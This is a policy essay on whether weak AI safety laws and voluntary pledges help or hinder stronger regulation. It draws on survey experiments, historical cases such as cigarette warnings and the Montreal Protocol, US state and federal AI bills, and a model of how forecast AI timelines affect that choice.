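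In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) studied how support for legislation changes when companies announce that they are changing a contested practice, for instance by switching to cage-free eggs. An announcement could reduce support if people conclude that the private sector is already solving the problem, or increase it if people realize for the first time that there is a problem that merits a law. In two studies, Dana and Nadler found that announcements can increase support, although the effect depends on people's politics.

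Both reactions can occur in the same person. In a US experiment published in 2021, conservatives and moderates who read about companies' efforts against climate change became more supportive of cutting emissions, because they thought private action was feasible and effective. But they also became less worried about climate change, which lowered their support for government policy. The two effects tended to cancel each other out.

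### Why the results differ

Money may not explain why the Swiss results differed from those of the carbon tax and industry experiments. The Swiss participants had a small amount of money at stake, while participants in the other experiments only gave opinions. But the Swiss participants also stated their voting intentions, with no money at stake, and they didn't turn against the law there either.

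The order of the questions doesn't explain the difference. Considering the weak measure first reduced support for the carbon tax, but the Swiss also considered the weak measure first, since they chose a fund before they considered the law.

Beliefs about effectiveness don't fully explain whether a weak measure reduces support for a strong one. People in the carbon tax experiments generally rated the green default at least as effective as the tax, which may be why they were willing to accept it instead. But Swiss participants also thought the climate fund made a real contribution, and those who rated its contribution highest tended to support the law more, perhaps because people who care about the climate like both.

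It may matter more whether people could see the weak measure as a replacement for the strong one. The green default was a rival government policy for a whole country's electricity customers, and the voluntary steps that most reduced support for regulation covered an entire industry. People could mistake either for a solution to the problem, but hardly anyone would think their own investment of 1,000 francs was one.

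The kind of law may also matter. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the same practice companies had already adopted. When some companies switch to cage-free eggs, they show that others could too. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond what companies had offered, so people could treat the offer as a substitute. If this explains the difference, voluntary safety plans from AI developers could make it easier to pass a law requiring such plans and harder to pass one that lets a regulator block models.

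This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by varying only the scope of the weak measure or only the strictness of the law. The experiments also took place in different countries and years. Swiss voters were in the middle of an intense campaign, with about 1,400 newspaper articles on climate change that month, so many had probably made up their minds. Probably few voters have followed the AI bills in Congress as closely, and people who have thought less about a subject may be easier to sway.

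### Small requests first, or large ones

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in everyday requests since the 1960s. In a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, a researcher asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road safety sign on their front lawns. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those whom a different researcher had asked two weeks before to display a small sign about safe driving. An earlier small request on a different subject, keeping California beautiful, still raised the figure to nearly half.

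If politics worked like this, weak laws would crowd in strong ones. But Dickens found a 1983 meta-analysis of this foot-in-the-door effect, by Arthur Beaman and colleagues, in which nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite one. Jerry Burger reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that several processes operate at once. People who grant a small request may come to think of themselves as supporters of the cause, which makes them more likely to grant a larger one. But the larger request can feel like an imposition if the same person makes it soon after the first.

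In the carbon tax experiments, people who had just considered the small policy were less willing to accept the large one, which is the reverse of a foot-in-the-door effect. This may be because a green default can make climate change seem under control, whereas a small sign on a lawn doesn't make the roads seem safe.

Another technique starts with a request so large that people refuse it. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two hours taking young offenders to the zoo, and 17% agreed. They first asked other students to work with young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. Everyone refused, but 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. The students probably saw the smaller request as a concession and felt they should make one in return. The effect disappeared when a different person made the second request. Later meta-analyses have found smaller effects on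 average.

In AI policy, this technique would mean demanding a ban on superintelligent AI and then settling for a law on safety plans. That might help the weak law pass, but it would not help the ban pass. The technique also might not work if a radical group made the first demand and a moderate group made the second.

In the carbon tax experiments, support for the green default was about the same whether people considered the tax first (87%) or second (84%). This wasn't a real test of the technique, because most of those who considered the tax first accepted it. But it suggests that campaigners can ask for the strong measure first without losing support for the weak one.

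### Presenting a weak measure without displacing a strong one

The last carbon tax experiment tested two ways of preventing the drop in support. As in the earlier experiments, fewer people supported the tax if they considered the default first (60%) than if they considered the tax first (70%). The researchers told a third group, who also considered the default first, that the default would have very little effect on emissions, and 72% of them supported the tax. A fourth group learned that the government could use revenue from the tax to lower other taxes, and 73% of them supported it. Both figures were significantly higher than 60%.

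Support for the default was only slightly lower with the honest description (79%) than without it (82%), and the difference could be chance. But because each group had fewer than 200 people, the true drop could be as large as 11 points.

The experiment does not show how the messages worked, because nobody heard them without considering the default first. The promise of lower taxes probably makes a carbon tax more popular in any circumstances, so it may have offset the crowding out without preventing it. The message about the default is better evidence, because it did not praise the tax. But it also described household electricity as only a small part of the problem, and that alone may have persuaded some people that a broader policy was necessary.

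A campaigner for a law requiring AI developers to publish safety plans could copy this message by saying that the law doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. This message is harder to deliver in a legislature than in a survey, because opponents could quote it as proof that the law is pointless, and a sponsor who wants credit for solving the problem may refuse to repeat it.

Campaigners could take another approach to voluntary pledges by drawing attention to the developers that have not signed. In the industry experiments, support for regulation fell much less when some companies stayed out. Malhotra also suggests that independent bodies should audit what companies do and tell the public what they find. These audits could help most where every company has signed a pledge that requires very little.

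### An experiment on AI policy

All of this evidence comes from other fields. No published experiment seems to test whether a weak AI rule changes support for a strong one, although one would not be hard to run.

Researchers could ask several thousand Americans whether Congress should let a regulator block AI models it judges dangerous. Before the question, they would assign each participant at random to one of four groups:

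- The first group reads nothing about existing AI laws.
- The second learns that California and New York already require developers to publish safety plans.
- The third learns the same, along with an accurate account of how little those laws can prevent.
- The fourth reads about an AI law on an unrelated subject, such as children's use of chatbots.

If support is lower in the second group than in the first, the publishing laws are probably crowding out the blocking power. If it is just as low in the fourth, people may simply feel there are enough AI laws. The third group shows whether being honest about a weak law's limits prevents the drop in support. The state laws are real, so the researchers would not have to deceive anyone. But some people in the first group would already know about them, which would make the measured effect too small.

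This design tests the effect of a weak law that has already passed. To test a weak bill that is still competing with a stronger one, the researchers would let some participants choose either bill, both or neither, as in the carbon tax experiments. Other groups could read about a voluntary pledge made by all leading developers or by half of them.

Experiments could also usefully vary what people believe about the weak measure. In *Beliefs about the Climate Impact*, researchers gave a random group of investors a summary of academic experts' expectations before asking what they would pay for a green fund. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) used a survey of 2,112 people to study whether calling companies' shallow voluntary measures "greenwashing" affects support for regulation. An AI experiment could include both an expert forecast of how much risk a publishing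 law removes and a critic's statement that the law is only for show.

Opinions alone would be weak evidence, so participants should also have the option to give part of their payment to a campaign for or against one of the federal bills, or to message their representative. The researchers could contact them again a few months later, since an effect that lasts only minutes would hardly matter to a bill that takes a year to pass. A separate survey of congressional staff would be harder to arrange but more informative about the people who write the laws.

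Smaller effects require more participants to detect. If half of the first group supports the blocking power, the researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 15 percentage points. They would need about 600 in each group for a drop of 8 points, and about 15,000 for a drop of 1.6 points.

Those last two figures are the break-even drops from the earlier example, in which the strong measure was ten or fifty times as good as the weak one. They are drops in the chance that legislators adopt the strong measure, which may not change by the same amount as public support. Even if it did, an ordinary survey could miss a loss of support large enough to make the weak measure harmful when the strong one is fifty times as good.

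## Whether weak laws have led to stronger ones

Surveys can measure how people feel about a law, but only the historical record can show what legislatures do over the next thirty years. Even then, we can't observe what they would have done without the weak law.

### How one law affects the next

Pre-emption is the most direct way for a weak law to block a stronger one, but a weak law also changes who will campaign for the next one. Campaigns often win with the help of allies who care about only one part of a problem. If the weak law fixes that part, those allies stop campaigning. Companies also build products and compliance departments around the weak rule and don't want to rebuild them.

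The same kinds of change can help stronger laws pass. An agency that enforces a weak law has a reason to ask for more power. Some companies may start to favour stricter rules because they have already paid to meet a high standard and want their competitors to pay too, or because they sell the safer substitute.

State laws can also make companies want a federal law, since one rule is easier to follow than fifty. Ted Lieu used this as leverage in November 2026, when he asked the industry whether it wanted action from the federal government or from 50 states, Broadband Breakfast reported. But companies may want a weak federal law that overrides state laws, so state laws can make a federal law more likely without making a strong one more likely.

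### When voluntary action delays a law

Companies can also prevent a law by acting before it passes. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a game between a company, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator. At any time, the company can clean up voluntarily or the regulator can impose a rule. The regulator would rather the company acted, because that saves the trouble of regulating. The company would rather delay, though not so long that a rule comes first, so both may wait.

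In a simplified version with invented numbers and no boycott, suppose a company does $20 million of harm to the public each year. A law would end the harm, but passing and enforcing it would cost the government $100 million. Voluntary action would end the harm just as well and cost the government nothing. If the company could not act voluntarily, the government would legislate at once, since five years of harm would cost as much as the law.

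Now suppose the company can act, and does so at a rate of 20% a year. Waiting a year costs the public $20 million in harm and brings a 20% chance of saving $100 million, which is also worth $20 million, so the government is equally willing to wait or to legislate. The company saves $10 million for each year it delays, but a law would cost it $100 million more than acting voluntarily. If the government legislates at a rate of 10% a year, the company is equally willing to wait or to act. At these rates, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour.

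The company acts voluntarily or the government passes a law at a combined rate of 30% a year, so the average wait is three years and four months. The company acts first in two cases out of three. The public can expect about $67 million of harm during the wait, plus a one-third chance of paying $100 million for a law. The total is $100 million, the same as the cost of an immediate law, so the government gains nothing from the possibility of voluntary action. The company is $100 million better off than under an immediate law, and activists who care only about the harm are worse off.

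Egorov and Harstad reach the same conclusion about winners and losers in their fuller model, but only when a regulator is ready to act. Without such a regulator, companies act to avoid or end boycotts, and activists gain. So a voluntary pledge that would be good news if a law had no chance can be bad news when one is near.

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and largely concerns steps such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it leaves room for later regulation. A year earlier, when Congress was unlikely to pass anything, such an accord would have displaced very little. By the autumn of 2026 legislators were drafting serious bills, and the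 model predicts delay in that situation. The accord did not stop them from proposing stricter bills in the next three months, but it could still delay those bills.

The example assumes that voluntary action ends the harm completely. A company could also prevent the law with a step that leaves some harm, as long as that harm costs less than the $100 million needed to legislate. That fits the experiments in which modest voluntary steps by a whole industry reduced support for regulation.

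### Cigarette warnings

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, soon proposed compulsory warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. The FTC first wanted the warning to say that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases, according to Cry Wolf Project's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*. The industry lobbied against it. By June the FTC had agreed to let manufacturers choose their own words, as long as they said clearly that smoking can kill, as Friedman recounts on History.com.

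Congress intervened before the rule took effect. Its act of July 1965 required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health". The warning didn't mention cancer or death, and advertisements didn't need one. For four years, no federal, state or local body could require anything more. In a later case about smokers' right to sue, a lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the industry had asked Congress for this pre-emption.

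This is unusually good evidence of crowding out, because the stronger measure already existed and the weak law cancelled it. But the FTC's rule might not have survived anyway, because the companies disputed the agency's authority and would probably have sued.

The four-year bar also had the unintended effect of forcing Congress to take up the subject again, because the FTC and the states would otherwise have been free to act when it ended in 1969. The resulting Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act strengthened the label and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. According to the CDC, it also stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising for health reasons and again delayed the FTC's warnings in advertisements. This time the bar on the states had no end date.

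American cigarette packs didn't have to mention lung cancer until 1985, two decades after the FTC's rule would have required a similar warning. The dispute over what the 1965 act displaced was still going in 2008, when the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the act did not block certain claims under state law, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009) explains.

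The historian Allan Brandt told Friedman that the 1965 rules were very weak, but that they showed it was politically possible to regulate a powerful industry in the United States. But he also said that using Congress to pre-empt agencies became the industry's overall strategy. The value of the precedent is harder to judge than the loss of warnings, which is easy to document, because the Surgeon General's report had given legislators a strong reason to act whatever Congress did in 1965.

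### The partial test ban

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Radioactive fallout from the tests alarmed people worldwide, and in 1958 the three governments began negotiating a ban on all testing. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified documents to explain why those negotiations failed.

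The main obstacle was inspection. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. They first asked for about 20 visits a year and later considered 8 to 10 enough, and President Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered 2 or 3 and would go no higher. The American demand rested partly on a mistake by Air Force analysts, who had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Their work was so secret that it took years for anyone to find the error.

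In August 1963 the three governments settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they continued testing for about three more decades. Negotiators didn't complete a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it.

The partial treaty probably did not displace a full ban in 1963. The negotiators had tried for almost five years to get one, and the Soviets had rejected a partial ban until that spring. The case for crowding out is stronger in the following years. PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* argues that public pressure to end testing declined once fallout was no longer a major worry. Many supporters had wanted to stop the fallout, and the treaty had largely done so.

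The treaty also protected the interests of those who opposed a full ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated it in the Senate, approved it on conditions that included continued testing. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

However, PeaceVoice also credits the treaty with easing the Cold War, and the historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. The campaign for a full ban revived as the Cold War ended, which suggests that relations between the superpowers mattered more than the treaty did. If the three governments had refused a partial ban, public anger might have forced them to accept a full one, or they might have kept testing in the open air for years.

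The treaty was a strong measure against fallout and a weak one against the arms race, so an evaluator should assess it separately for each danger. Similarly, a law that stopped AI agents from breaking into companies' computers could satisfy people who worry about hacking, which would leave fewer allies for the campaign for a law to prevent loss of control of AI.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more hopeful case. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their consumption by 1998, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*. In London in 1990, governments agreed that developed countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and two years later in Copenhagen they brought the deadline forward to 1996. The treaty began with 24 countries. By 2012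 it had 197 and covered nearly 100 substances, according to UNEP's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2012).

The negotiators designed the Montreal Protocol to be tightened. Governments had to review its limits at least every four years, starting in 1990. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covered, and the new limits bound every member without new ratification. By the time the treaty took effect in January 1989, a strong push to amend it was already under way, "as anticipated", according to the encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol*. The London meeting also created a fund to help poorer countries comply, which made a full ban easier for them to accept.

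The treaty also changed companies' incentives. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had opposed regulation for years, but it could expect to sell substitutes once CFCs were restricted everywhere. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) attributes much of the rapid tightening to expert panels the treaty set up. Engineers from companies that used CFCs sat on these panels and found that they could replace the chemicals faster than expected.

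The scientific evidence also grew stronger. In March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, an international panel reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere and not just over Antarctica. Within weeks, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments might have agreed on a strong treaty because of that evidence even without the weak one, though they would have had to start without its review process, panels or agreed list of chemicals.

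An earlier measure against the same chemicals was not soon followed by a stronger one. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, the use that consumers knew about. Public interest then faded, and a 1980 proposal to limit other uses was never adopted. The ban may have satisfied people too easily, but the proposal may also have failed because a new president took office in 1981 and scientists lowered their estimates of the damage for a few years.

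Legislators could copy the Montreal Protocol's review dates more easily than its other features. The test ban treaty only declared in its preamble that its members wanted to end all testing, but set no date for doing so. The cigarette act had no review process, but the end of its four-year bar served as a deadline. Three cases can't establish that deadlines matter this much, but a deadline at least prevents a legislature from ignoring the subject.

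### State laws on frontier AI

The state laws on the most powerful AI models began with a stricter bill that failed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them if their technology harmed people (Myrow, 2024, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*). Nancy Pelosi and several other members of Congress opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly on the grounds that a bill covering only the largest models might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models but requires less of their developers.

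| Bill or law | Main duties | How strict it is |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Safety plan, reasonable care to prevent disasters, ability to shut models down, outside audits | Strictest of the five |
| New York's RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Safety plan, appropriate safeguards against disasters, penalties of up to $30 million | Weaker than SB 1047, with no shutdown requirement |
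| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Published safety plan, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Weaker than both, with no general duty to make safeguards adequate |
| RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours, penalties of $1 million for a first violation | Much weaker than the version passed, slightly stricter than SB 53 on reporting |
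| Illinois's SB 315, signed July 2026 | Published safety plan, incident reports, yearly independent audits from 2028 | Stricter than SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |

Each law that has taken effect or soon will is at least slightly stricter in some respect than the one before it. But if we count all the bills that legislatures passed, they became weaker in 2025 and have only partly regained their strength since. Illinois brought back outside audits, but these check whether a developer complies with the law, not whether its models are safe enough to release. None of the three laws lets a regulator block a model.

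New York may be a case of a weak law displacing a stronger one, because California's SB 53 gave Governor Kathy Hochul an existing weaker law to point to. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, would have required developers to take appropriate safeguards against disasters that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amended it, and the amendments replaced much of the text with language modelled on SB 53.

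But Hochul might then have vetoed the act or weakened it in some other way. Technology companies were lobbying against it, and President Trump had just ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Salib had predicted that states would copy a well-drafted law, and expected that law to be RAISE. Instead, New York copied California, which reduced New York's protection. Illinois then adopted similar duties and added audits.

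The bills' supporters and critics also disagree about whether the lighter laws are a first step or already go far enough. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Anyone who agrees might see SB 53 as an improvement on SB 1047, even though it requires less.

Legislators can also weaken a law after passing it. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 that dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the act, the state replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can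 Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### Federal attempts to override the states

While states passed these laws, the federal government tried several times to override them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Salib pointed out that the ban came with no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

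President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the FTC invited comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may discourage a state from passing one.

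In Congress, pre-emption became part of a bargain in which companies would accept federal safety rules and escape state ones. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, combined new federal oversight with a three-year bar on state laws about AI model development, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, but it offered more in exchange, including a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

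How much is lost in such a bargain depends on what the states would have done during the bar. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a December panel at which the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, replied that companies needed one consistent standard and that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. A bar that ends on a fixed date at least brings Congress back to the subject, as the cigarette act did. But Congress might renew the bar or make it permanent, as it did for cigarettes in 1969.

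As of December 2026, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. The bills differ mostly in who judges a model and how binding the judgement is.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
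| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release | No Republican sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Set safety standards, block models, limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start only after 18 months |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require human oversight of AI research, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. All three bills are stricter than any state law in force, and the two newest are stricter than SB 1047 in important ways.

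### Why the order of events doesn't show cause

Someone who believes that weak laws crowd in stronger ones could point to the order of events. California required safety plans, Illinois added audits, and then Congress began to consider blocking powers. The contents of the bills give this account some support, because the FRONTIER Act's published plans, incident reports and audits resemble duties that states had already imposed. Federal legislators could therefore draw on working examples.

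But the stronger ideas are older than the weak laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI was already calling for the licensing of powerful models in 2023. The MONITOR Act would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice of approving models into law, so it has a closer precedent in federal practice than in California law.

Growing public concern could also have produced both the state laws and the federal bills. Bullock dates a shift in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws. The break-ins by AI agents followed that summer. In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That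 question combined AI safety with the cost of data centres, so it doesn't show how many voters wanted safety laws. Still, sponsors published outlines of both the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, sixteen days after the election. The state laws were already months or years old, so they don't explain that timing well.

A shared cause can make a weak law look helpful even when it does harm. Suppose half of all states are worried about AI and half are not. Worried states have an 80% chance of passing a weak law and a 50% chance of later passing a strong one. For the others, the chances are 20% and 5%. Suppose also that passing the weak law doesn't change a state's chance of passing the strong one.

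Of the states that pass the weak law, 80% are worried, so 41% later pass the strong law. Of those that don't pass the weak law, only 20% are worried, and 14% later pass the strong law. The weak law appears to nearly triple the chance of a strong one, even though it has no effect. If the weak law halved that chance, states with it would still pass the strong law more often, by 20.5% to 14%. An evaluator could find the true effect by comparing worried states only with other worried states, but would first need to measure how worried each state was before the weak law passed.

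### Comparisons that would help

The best comparisons are between places where the weak law passed or failed for reasons unrelated to public concern. One state might pass a bill by a few votes while another with similar voters narrowly rejects it, or a governor might veto it for personal reasons. Legislative schedules can also affect whether it passes, because a few state legislatures, including Texas's, normally meet only every other year, and an alarming incident may come just before one state's session and just after another's. The evaluator would then follow both states long enough for each to have a fair chance to pass a stronger law.

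A useful study would choose its outcome in advance, such as whether a state adopts compulsory outside audits or a power to block models. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have made AI companies publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, much as California does, but Fiefia withdrew it in 2026 and plans to bring it back. Connecticut passed a narrower law on internal risk reports and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States*. An evaluator could check whether states with laws that require companies to publish more adopt audits sooner than Utah and Connecticut. With so few states, one governor's opinion could decide the result.

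The states also influence one another. If SB 53 made it easier for Illinois to require audits, a comparison between California and Illinois would miss that effect, because it would assume that California's law had no effect on Illinois. One state's rules can also change how the largest developers behave in all the others, since those developers sell everywhere. Comparing countries avoids some of these problems, but countries differ in so many other ways that it would be hard to attribute a difference in later laws to one earlier law.

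Smoking policy has more cases. Some states limited smoking in public places and barred towns from going further, which is called pre-emption, while others passed similar limits but let towns go further. If towns that were free to go further later passed strict rules much more often than towns that were barred, that would be good evidence about the effect of pre-emption. It would be weaker evidence on whether weak laws breed complacency, because both groups had a weak law.

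### The cases that nobody remembers

Most arguments on this subject use a handful of famous cases, which distorts the count because a weak law is more likely to become famous if a stronger one followed it. Suppose legislatures pass 100 weak laws, and stronger laws follow 10 of them within a decade. If historians write about all 10, because each makes a good story, but only 5 of the other 90, their readers would find that stronger laws followed in 10 of 15 cases, or 67%, when the true figure is 10%.

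The bias can also run the other way. Critics of weak laws remember the cigarette act because the stronger rule it cancelled is on record. When a weak law reduces support for a strong bill that nobody has yet drafted, it leaves no such record. There is usually no record either when a weak law prevents a worse outcome, such as a permanent bar on state regulation.

Looking backwards from strong laws is no better. Legislatures rarely begin with their strictest rule, so most strong laws would have weaker predecessors whether the weak laws helped, hindered or did nothing. An evaluator should instead list every weak law passed in a field during a fixed period, before finding out what became of each, and follow them all for the same number of years. The list should also include places that considered a weak law and rejected it. Without them, the evaluator could estimate p₁, the chance of a strong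 law after a weak one, but not p₀, the chance of a strong law without one.

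## How the time remaining changes the choice

Congress did not require cigarette packs to mention lung cancer until two decades after it passed its first, weaker warning law. The stronger warning could still save lives despite the delay, but a strong AI law passed after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent it. If a weak measure is valuable mainly because it leads to a stronger one, campaigners need to know whether there will be time to pass the stronger one.

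### A model with a one-year detour

Suppose campaigners aim directly at the strong measure, and legislators adopt it at a constant rate of 0.10 a year. In any short period, the chance of adoption is then 0.10 times the length of the period in years, as long as legislators haven't adopted the measure already. The chance that they adopt it within T years is

1 − e^(−0.10T)

Alternatively, the campaigners can go for the weak measure first. That takes a year, with no chance of the strong measure in the meantime. Afterwards the rate is 0.15, perhaps because the weak measure has set up a testing body that the strong one needs. The chance of the strong measure within T years is then

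1 − e^(−0.15(T − 1))

| Time window | Chance of the strong measure, aiming directly | Chance of the strong measure, weak one first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 0% |
| 2 years | 18% | 14% |
| 3 years | 26% | 26% |
| 5 years | 39% | 45% |
| 10 years | 63% | 74% |
| 13 years | 73% | 83% |

Passing the weak measure first raises the chance of getting the strong one from 63% to 74% over ten years, but lowers it from 18% to 14% over two. The chances are equal at three years because passing the weak measure first gives up one year at a rate of 0.10 and adds only 0.05 to the rate in each later year, so it takes two more years to catch up. If the window closes after one year, the weak measure passes too late to help the strong one.

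In general, if the rate is a without the weak measure and b with it, and the detour takes d years, the two routes give the strong measure the same chance when the window is bd/(b − a) years. A weak measure that raised the rate only to 0.12 would need a window of more than six years. One that raised it to 0.15 but took six months to pass would need more than 18 months. These figures count only the chance of getting the strong measure. A full calculation would also count the risk that the weak measure itself removes, which favours the detour.

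### Changing the assumptions

In the model, the weak measure is certain to pass. If it has only a 50% chance of passing, and the rate stays at 0.10 when it fails, the tie moves from three years to just over five. But work on the weak measure may not stop all progress on the strong one. If the strong measure still has a rate of 0.05 during the first year, the tie comes at two years.

The model also assumes that the strong measure works as soon as legislators adopt it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. With that delay, legislators would have to pass the act at least 18 months before the window closed, so the tie would come at four and a half years.

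Constant rates are unrealistic because public concern rises and falls. Suppose the direct rate is 0.05 in the first year and 0.15 in the second, and the weak measure raises the second year's rate by half. Over two years, the direct route has an 18% chance and the detour 20%, because the detour gives up only the year with the lower rate. If the rates come in the opposite order, as they might after an alarming incident, the direct route's chance is still 18% but the detour's falls to 7%. The months after a warning incident are therefore a bad time to work only on a weak measure.

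A weak measure can also lengthen the time remaining. If it delays dangerous AI by as long as it took to pass, passing it first works better than campaigning directly for the stronger measure whenever more than a year remains. Campaigners with little time left should look for weak measures that slow development, and be more doubtful of those that only build institutions.

### How much time is left

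Forecasters disagree about whether we have more or less than the three years at which the routes tie. Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. If the window closes then, campaigners have about a year, and only the direct route has any chance of working.

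The main reason for this forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If the window stays open that long, going for the weak measure first raises the chance of the strong one from 73% to 83%.

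The two sides disagree mainly about whether better software can replace more hardware. If AI researchers keep finding much more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips, each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a long feedback loop is too weak to justify high confidence in one. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) also forecasts gradual change, unless something breaks the trend, such as AI that improves itself. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes a position between the two sides. He expects superintelligence by 2030, which would make the two routes almost equal.

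Past forecasts give some reason to plan for a shorter window. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much. But the short forecasts are unstable too. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's model gave May 2031 as its central date for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to the Japanese technology editor Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. Within a year, the group's forecast had changed so much that the detour, which had looked sensible, looked hopeless.

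### Choosing a route without knowing the date

Since nobody knows the date, campaigners should average the results over the possible windows. Suppose a two-year window and a ten-year window are equally likely. The direct route then has a 41% chance overall and the detour 44%. Compared with the direct route, the detour's chance is 4 percentage points lower in the short window and 11 points higher in the long one, so the direct route is better only if the short window is at least 72% likely. If the short window is one year instead of two, the detour loses more, and that threshold falls to 53%.

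Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a more spread-out forecast, with a 25% chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. We can approximate this with four equally likely windows of 1, 5, 13 and 25 years. The direct route then has a 53% chance and the detour 56%. The rates are too rough for that difference to matter, so someone with this forecast should choose on other grounds, such as how much risk the weak measure removes by itself.

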